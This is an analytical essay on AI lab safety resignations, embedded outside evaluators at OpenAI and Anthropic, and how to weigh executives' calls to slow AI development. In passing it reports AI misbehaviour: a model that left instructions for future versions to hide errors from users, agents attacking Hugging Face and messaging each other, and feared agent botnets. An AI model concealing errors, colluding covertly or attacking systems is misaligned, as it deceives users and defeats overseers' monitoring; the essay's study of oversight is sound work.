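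Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity this decade. Several current employees of AI companies backed up much of this. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk of human extinction over the next decade at more than 10%. Two current Anthropic employees also agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Because these people chose to speak up, their statements don't show how common the fear is, but they do show that some current employees share it.

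Coxon's accusation that neither company was acting responsibly is a judgement, and Hubinger was more charitable. Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best", though it had no plan yet for making an AI smarter than people obey its creators, and he considered the risk from current models low. Coxon also thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but he argued that no company could responsibly build an AI smarter than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His resignation is therefore stronger evidence that one Anthropic researcher thought no company's efforts could be enough than that Anthropic neglected safety.

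Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic were due to vest (become his to keep). Someone who only wanted attention would probably have waited, so the sacrifice makes his sincerity more credible, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

David Robinson is a better witness on the narrower question of how carefully OpenAI tests its models, because he saw the process repeatedly. He led the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches before leaving, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He complained that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

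Employees who leave, even well-informed ones, are an unrepresentative group. The most worried have the strongest reason to go, and those who leave for better pay or family reasons rarely write publicly about it. People can also leave for several reasons at once. One researcher left Anthropic in February 2026, amid a run of warnings from insiders, partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Those who stay are unrepresentative too, since they have salaries and shares to protect and may want to believe that their work is safe.

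Coxon and Paul Christiano disagreed less about the danger than about where they could do something about it. OpenAI announced Christiano's move to its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Christiano wrote that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without better ways to align it, and that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that he called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company.

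The number of departures can be more informative than any single letter if there is something to compare it with. TNW, citing Business Insider, reported that twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August. Several had run commercial parts of the business, so the loss of a head of safety that year was not unusual in itself.

The 2024 departures stand out more. Fortune (2024) reported that August that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that departures had cut the staff working on AGI safety from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo said that people focused on such work were "being increasingly marginalized", though he admitted he hadn't seen what happened behind the scenes. OpenAI's total staff grew from about 770 to 1,700 between late 2023 and October 2024, so a general exodus can't explain the losses.

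## Comparing a promise with its delivery: outside evaluators in 2026

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay in which he called for AI companies to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Both companies have since signed up evaluators and announced terms, so outsiders can compare each promise with what the company had delivered by early December.

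### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Nolan called the access "permanent" and "employee-level". "Permanent" is slightly stronger than "ongoing", because Anthropic could end ongoing access after two years without contradicting itself. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

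Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised this as a pledge to "do the same" as Anthropic. That would mean Altman accepted all of Amodei's terms, but his quoted words cover only access. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also said that month that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies could protect sensitive information. These conditions already made the promise narrower than "employee-like access" suggests.

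An assessor can test the phrase against what employees have. Employees stay until someone ends the arrangement, use the company's internal systems, talk to colleagues without asking permission, and read the messages their colleagues post. But they don't usually choose which questions to work on and can't freely publish what they find, so the assessor has to judge those two terms against the companies' other statements.

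Evaluators already had some access before September, and an assessor shouldn't count that access as delivery. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and decided which non-public information METR could disclose. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each organization sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they had no right to tell readers what OpenAI had redacted.

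### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, though Apollo did not say when they would start. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, which Apollo calls subversion. OpenAI has some reason to worry about this, because it found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the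 reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will get code, data, training results and copies of models saved partway through training.

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering.

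Apollo will publish two reports under similar rules. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its findings.

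METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed and can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that this assessment is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

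Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI approves in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce can use. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable for safety without giving the public much of a check on OpenAI.

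| Term | What the promise implied | OpenAI's first phase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo; one training run for METR's first assessment; more to follow | Too early to say |
| Systems | Those an employee doing similar work would use | Selected models, code, data and records, agreed with each assessor | Partly met |
| Staff contact | Any colleague | Approved employees; assessors can ask for others | Partly met |
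| Internal messages | Those an employee can read | No access to Slack, where staff exchange messages | Unmet |
| Choice of questions | Agreed scope, by OpenAI's own September statement | Agreed scope; METR sets priorities within one training run | Met |
| Freedom to publish | Assessors control their findings; OpenAI protects sensitive information | Redactions, which Apollo can disclose; limits on using what staff say | Partly met |

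If Amodei's description of the evaluators' job is the standard, OpenAI only partly meets it on the choice of questions, because evaluators limited to agreed topics can't check every safety commitment.

The restrictions on staff contact and messages matter most, because outsiders learn about problems the contract didn't anticipate by talking to staff and reading their messages. An evaluator who could read Slack and talk to anyone would have been more likely to hear about the agents' messages to each other in May, and to ask what they meant, than one who was testing agreed claims with a list of approved contacts.

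Even so, the new terms are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo is sending six people for four months, up from two people for three weeks, and it can tell readers when redactions weaken its conclusions.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

On 29 September, before it signed, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access". It pointed out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, whose causes arose much earlier in development. The November terms let Apollo look earlier in development, which addresses part of its argument, but they don't give it an employee's access. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

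Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report republished by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. Von Arx said to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and often approved the individual researchers. Different terms make some sense when the assessors have different jobs. Approving individuals is harder to justify unless OpenAI limits itself to security checks, because it could use this power to keep out a critic.

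OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and ask the company to put in writing what they have learned informally.

The first point is true, and Anthropic said the same in September. It explains why a company might start cautiously, but Altman chose the standard himself, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. OpenAI also had a draft to work from. On 14 October, METR had proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

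The risk of leaks is a better defence of OpenAI's restrictions, but it can't explain all of them. An evaluator who works at two rival companies could carry secrets from one to the other, even by accident. Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about this, and that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping people from evaluating two companies at once. But Anthropic uses one of the same evaluators and still gave METR freer contact with its staff.

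### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was negotiating with evaluators, it fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

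Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers told OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in writing that communications about the firings had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. They also urged the company to keep its promise on outside monitors.

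OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter covered. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and restated its commitment to embedding outside assessors.

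Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the researchers shared or with whom, and it may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. The researchers know what they did but have an interest in how people see it. If Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, OpenAI should at least be able to say which rule he broke by talking to METR.

The dismissals matter for the evaluator promise, whatever the reason for them. An employee who has seen METR's main contact lose his job may say less to the next evaluator, even if the contract permits the conversation. OpenAI's approved list could help a little by making clear who may speak, but employees left off it now have more reason to stay quiet.

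Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. METR was still among the four organisations OpenAI signed in November, though on a narrower scope than METR wanted. When OpenAI announced those agreements, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against the company, but he also worked on this kind of access, and the published terms support his claim that Altman overpromised. OpenAI's next steps should show whether it means to abandon the promise or is only late in keeping it.

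### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's essay. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The announcement contained few terms, and Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled.

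Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. By 8 October its talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's employee-like access had begun.

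Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that METR has six people at Anthropic, with office space, company hardware and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams.

| Term | What METR received at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Access had begun by 15 October | Too early to say |
| Systems | Roughly those of the risk-assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Mostly met |
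| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Met |
| Internal messages | Not among the listed exclusions | Too early to say |
| Choice of questions | METR controls its methods, criteria and conclusions, by Anthropic's account | Met |
| Freedom to publish | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge them publicly | Partly met |

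Many employees presumably can't see customer data or lawyers' advice either, so those exclusions fit the promise. Excluding model architecture, the technical design of a model, is more debatable. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak this information, but says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff, including those on other projects with Anthropic.

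The right to publish appears more limited in practice than on paper. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to rivals. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement because they can't check the reasoning themselves.

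METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have come under a separate agreement from the embedded team's. If not, Anthropic's October description understated its right to redact. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR and Redwood did not have that right in their summer pilot at OpenAI.

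Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Amodei promised employee-like access to "a team", so METR's access is enough to fulfil the promise, but an assessor shouldn't count every organisation Anthropic names as further delivery.

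Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic raise a different problem. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people running the joint business would have reason to dislike a harsh report.

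Even an independent team with wide access may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell welcomed the access but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three outside researchers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

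### Google, Meta and xAI

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories agreed to independent evaluations, which is less than Amodei and Altman promised, since a company can hire an outside auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access. The deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, so it is too early to say whether Google, Meta and xAI have kept their promise. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. If one of them makes a more specific promise, an assessor can check it against the same six terms.

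### When to judge, and against which promise

A judgement can depend on when it is made. On 5 October, an assessor would have found Anthropic seeking the editorial control that Amodei had renounced 23 days earlier. Ten days later, METR was inside the company and Anthropic had given up its veto. The fastest announcement was also the least informative, because Anthropic named Accenture before settling what Accenture would be allowed to see.

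It is therefore fairer to choose the dates in advance. If Apollo started work when OpenAI announced its programme, Apollo's four months will end in mid-March 2027. By then outsiders should be able to see whether OpenAI has extended the work or replaced it with something longer, and whether Apollo's researchers could speak to more people than at the start. September 2027 would be a reasonable time to check whether METR is still at Anthropic and whether METR's team there has grown.

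When a company delivers only part of a promise, it helps to ask what it would have given up by delivering the rest. OpenAI gave its assessors models, code and data for agreed questions, which takes work but leaves the company in control of what they examine. It withheld unrestricted conversation and internal messages, which would have given up some of that control. A company that wanted credit for outside scrutiny without the surprises would divide access in much the same way, but so would a sincere company worried about leaks. The next phase will therefore be better evidence than the first.

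OpenAI also changed the promise it measured itself against. In November it presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thought they plausibly met those commitments, but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge of 12 September. On the day of the announcement, Altman said that outside opinions would be "increasingly important and valuable", replacing a commitment with a statement of values. The Superalignment pledge changed in a similar way in 2024, when "safety efforts" replaced superintelligence alignment.

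A company may have good reasons to revise a promise it made within hours of a rival's, but it should say so. Until OpenAI does, assessors should keep judging it by what Altman said in September. By that standard, the company has made a real start but is well short of what he promised. OpenAI could clear up much of the doubt by saying whether "employee-like access" is still the goal and, if so, when it expects its assessors to have it.

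## Judging executives' warnings and calls to slow down

In an essay mainly about why AI companies should slow down, Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, but he promised almost nothing about slowing down that an outsider could check. Legislators, investors and reporters still treat such calls as a sign of what a company will do. An assessor can't check whether an executive has kept a warning, as they could with a promise, but they can ask why the executive gave it and whether the company's behavior fits that explanation.

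### From one sentence in 2023 to proposed limits

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to IT Brew (2023), including Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Signing did not commit them to any action. Altman had criticised an earlier open letter for lacking technical detail about where AI companies should pause, and Fortune (2023) remarked that the new statement dropped the pause altogether.

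By 2026 the warnings included calls to slow down. On 4 June Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be a good thing "if it were possible" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2026). In September Amodei wrote, without that condition, that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

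Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic would act alone only on the first of his three steps, the evaluators. The second requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and the third requires governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, including China.

His rivals replied the same day. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to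 Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding finished models is different from slowing development, and it would do little about the two dangers Amodei described, because both arise inside companies before a model goes on sale.

Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal of 30 November is more concrete. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

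### Four explanations and what they predict

People usually explain these warnings in one of four ways. Each leads to different expectations about what the company will do next.

| Explanation | What the company should do next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief: the executives think the danger is real | Accept some costs to reduce the danger without waiting for rivals | The company gives up nothing, even where caution would be cheap |
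| Marketing: a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one | Give warnings near launches and share sales, and keep releasing models | The executives were already worried before they had anything to sell |
| A wish to shape regulation | Offer legislators rules that suit the company, and resist stricter ones | The company backs rules that would hurt it more than its rivals |
| A coordination problem: no company will slow down alone | Keep competing, but push for enforceable limits on everyone | The company leaves such limits out of its lobbying, or makes a long and costly pause alone |

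More than one of these explanations can be true of the same executive. In particular, the coordination problem could explain why an executive who sincerely believes the warning carries on anyway.

Suppose two companies each score the possible outcomes. Both slowing down is worth 3 to each of them, and both racing is worth 2. A company that races while the other slows gets 4, and the one that slows alone gets 1. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer that both slow down. Such a company will race while sincerely asking for an agreement to slow down. It will also be tempted to cheat on the agreement, since racing alone is worth 4 and slowing together is worth only 3, so the agreement needs inspectors and penalties.

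Suppose instead that the executives are more frightened, and winning the race is worth only 2.5 to them. They will slow down once they are sure their rival is doing so, which still requires inspectors but may not require penalties. In both cases, a company that really wants an agreement should ask for somebody to check compliance. Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark did complain that no third party could validate what the company was saying, according to WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). Altman and Brockman's proposal is weaker because it doesn't include a verifier.

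### Releases and spending since September

Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 sixteen days after Amodei's essay. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2, which thezvi's *AI #194* called the best choice for the hardest tasks. OpenAI shelved one model in September and released its successor in November.

These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Amodei called for slower growth in capability, but he never promised to hold back finished products, and much of the training for a model released in November may have happened before September. To test whether growth slowed, an assessor would have to compare how much each new model improves on the last, before and after September. The assessor would also have to find out what safety work the company did with any time it gained.

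OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models is more informative. Altman and Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost", and OpenAI paused without any agreement from its rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no company will slow down alone. A company interested only in publicity would not have chosen to go this far, although OpenAI was under legal and political pressure at the time.

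Clark has made a similar claim about Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had argued that companies worried about their unreleased models don't need permission to slow down. Clark replied that Anthropic had slowed down "multiple times in our history", but didn't say what it had slowed, when or for how long. If Clark is right, Sacks has a point about short delays, and the coordination problem would explain only why companies won't make long ones.

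Anthropic's spending is at odds with calls to slow down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed $500 billion of deals for computing power, a team designing the company's own chips and heavy spending on speeding up its AI research. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively, supporting California's SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepted that these were large sacrifices, but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

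Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety or for its principles. But of the choices just mentioned, only the Mythos delay slowed anything down, and it held up a release in April rather than the research. Calvin's list is about speed, and it shows a company preparing to go faster. That is equally consistent with the warning being marketing and with a coordination problem, but not with an executive who believes the warning and is willing to act on it alone.

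### The share sale

On 1 June, Anthropic had applied confidentially to sell shares. It kept to its plan after the essay, arguing that being a public company would make it more transparent, according to Kommersant's *Axios* (2026). Altman, by contrast, called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public and put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, a record.

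Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to win over investors before the planned listings. He told the Associated Press that the leading companies were building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). The timing fits this explanation, but the essay also came soon after the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so an executive who wasn't trying to win over investors might have published it the same week.

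Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence than timing. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. Amodei had written in September that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improvement in public while boasting about it to investors.

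Both descriptions can be accurate. Recursive self-improvement may make money for Anthropic and endanger everybody else, which would explain why companies find it hard to stop. Whether or not investors could sue over the difference, an assessor can check whether any AI company discloses in its prospectus that it may deliberately slow this cycle down and earn less as a result. Executives have good reason to tell investors this if they plan to slow down, and would rather avoid the subject if they don't.

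### Lobbying as a check on public statements

A draft bill is useful to compare with an essay because a bill has to say exactly who can do what. Anthropic gave a draft federal AI bill to a few congressional offices, and the public saw it in October only because someone leaked it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The bill would let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards. It would also override some state laws, but it contained no limits on the pace of development. Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy.

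The regulation explanation predicts that a company would want to override state laws, since it would rather follow one federal law that it helped write than several state laws written without it. But the motive could be more innocent. Cimino pointed out that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also restrain regulation, so even a company that badly wanted a strong law might have to offer them a concession like this. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. thezvi didn't think the draft came close to that, and argued that a company circulating a bill is showing Congress what it would settle for.

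Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states could, for example, still regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The change would improve the bill, but Anthropic made the promise after the leak, so it is better evidence of how the company responds to criticism than of what the company wanted when it expected little scrutiny.

The missing limits on pace are the bigger problem for Anthropic's account of itself. A company that can't slow down alone should want a limit on everyone more than anything else in the bill. Cimino's excuse was reasonable for a draft that Anthropic was circulating in September, although the company had been calling a slowdown desirable since June. The excuse won't work for the next draft, because at the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits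 to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic's lobbyists include those limits in the text they give Congress, the coordination explanation will look much stronger. If they leave them out again, an assessor should give Amodei's essays less weight.

Anthropic's record on state laws is also in dispute. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei counts his support for California's law among Anthropic's costly stands. Both could be true if the company asked for changes and then endorsed the result. Comparing Anthropic's letters to legislators with each version of the bill would show whether this happened.

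The same check works on other companies. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the federal agency that tests AI models, noticed that companies calling for oversight weren't asking that agency to do more of it. They wanted to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Election spending is worth checking too. Helen Toner said that industry spending to defeat candidates who talked about regulating AI was not very successful in the November midterms, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). If an executive publicly asked for limits but had paid for such a campaign, the request would be hard to believe.

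### What employees say

Staff views count against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. In July, two months before Amodei's essay, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the U.S. government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic, and that Coxon said the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt".

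Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) gave an insider's version of the coordination explanation. Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton had left Anthropic to join METR, and so had little reason to make excuses for the company.

Those who speak up may not be typical, but their statements make it unlikely that executives invented the danger to attract customers. Amodei was also working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed and years before it had a chatbot to sell. Of all the evidence here, this is the hardest to explain without sincere belief. But an executive can sincerely believe in a danger and also recognize that talking about it helps the business.

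### The critics' case

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it weakened its commitments and lobbied for rules that suited it. At least 80 people had signed the statement when it came out, and more than 1,000 had by 24 November.

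Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) lists an odd mix of signatories, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow; Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of developing AI faster; and Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of the rival company xAI. Verdon may not want Anthropic to slow down at all, and if he does, his reasons can't be the same as the Center for AI Safety's. But both agree that Anthropic's words and conduct don't match.

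The number of signatures adds little weight to the charges, because most signatories know no more about Anthropic than any other careful reader. Each charge has to be judged on its own evidence. Anthropic did weaken a commitment when its February policy removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Its prospectus shows that it is pursuing self-improvement. The leaked bill gives some support to the charge of self-serving lobbying. The claim that Anthropic is trying to "amass power" is about motive, and nothing Anthropic has done since September settles it.

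Other critics say the warnings harm public debate. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that OpenAI's various positions gave each audience something to like without committing the company to change course. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as its use in war. Daniel Kokotajlo is deeply worried about the danger himself, but thinks the companies' statements use up the public's willingness to act without achieving anything.

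Toner made a more general argument on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* the day after the midterms. She was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and said she would do it again. But when the host asked whether Altman could be trusted, she answered that we are in trouble if our hopes depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and points of view.

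In a September interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner said that all the leading companies will say they want to do things the right way, and that the question is whether we can trust them to when a rival is close behind. If she is right, it matters less which of the four explanations is true, because even a completely sincere chief executive can change his mind, lose his job or find that a competitor has left him no good options. Amodei has conceded part of this, telling 60 Minutes in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

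### Can a company call for a slowdown and keep racing?

Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the MisAnthropic Statement, but Amodei's second essay answers much of it. He wrote that careful companies can get the rest of the industry to improve by showing that good practices are affordable. For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. He admitted that this approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds everybody up.

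On this view, a careful company that drops out gives up its good influence and leaves the race to the others. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said much the same when the company changed its policy in February. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026).

Clark compared the situation to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while both still had them. Few people would call a government insincere for refusing to disarm before the other side had signed an agreement. Similarly, a company can say "we will slow down if the others do" and keep up with them in the meantime without contradicting itself.

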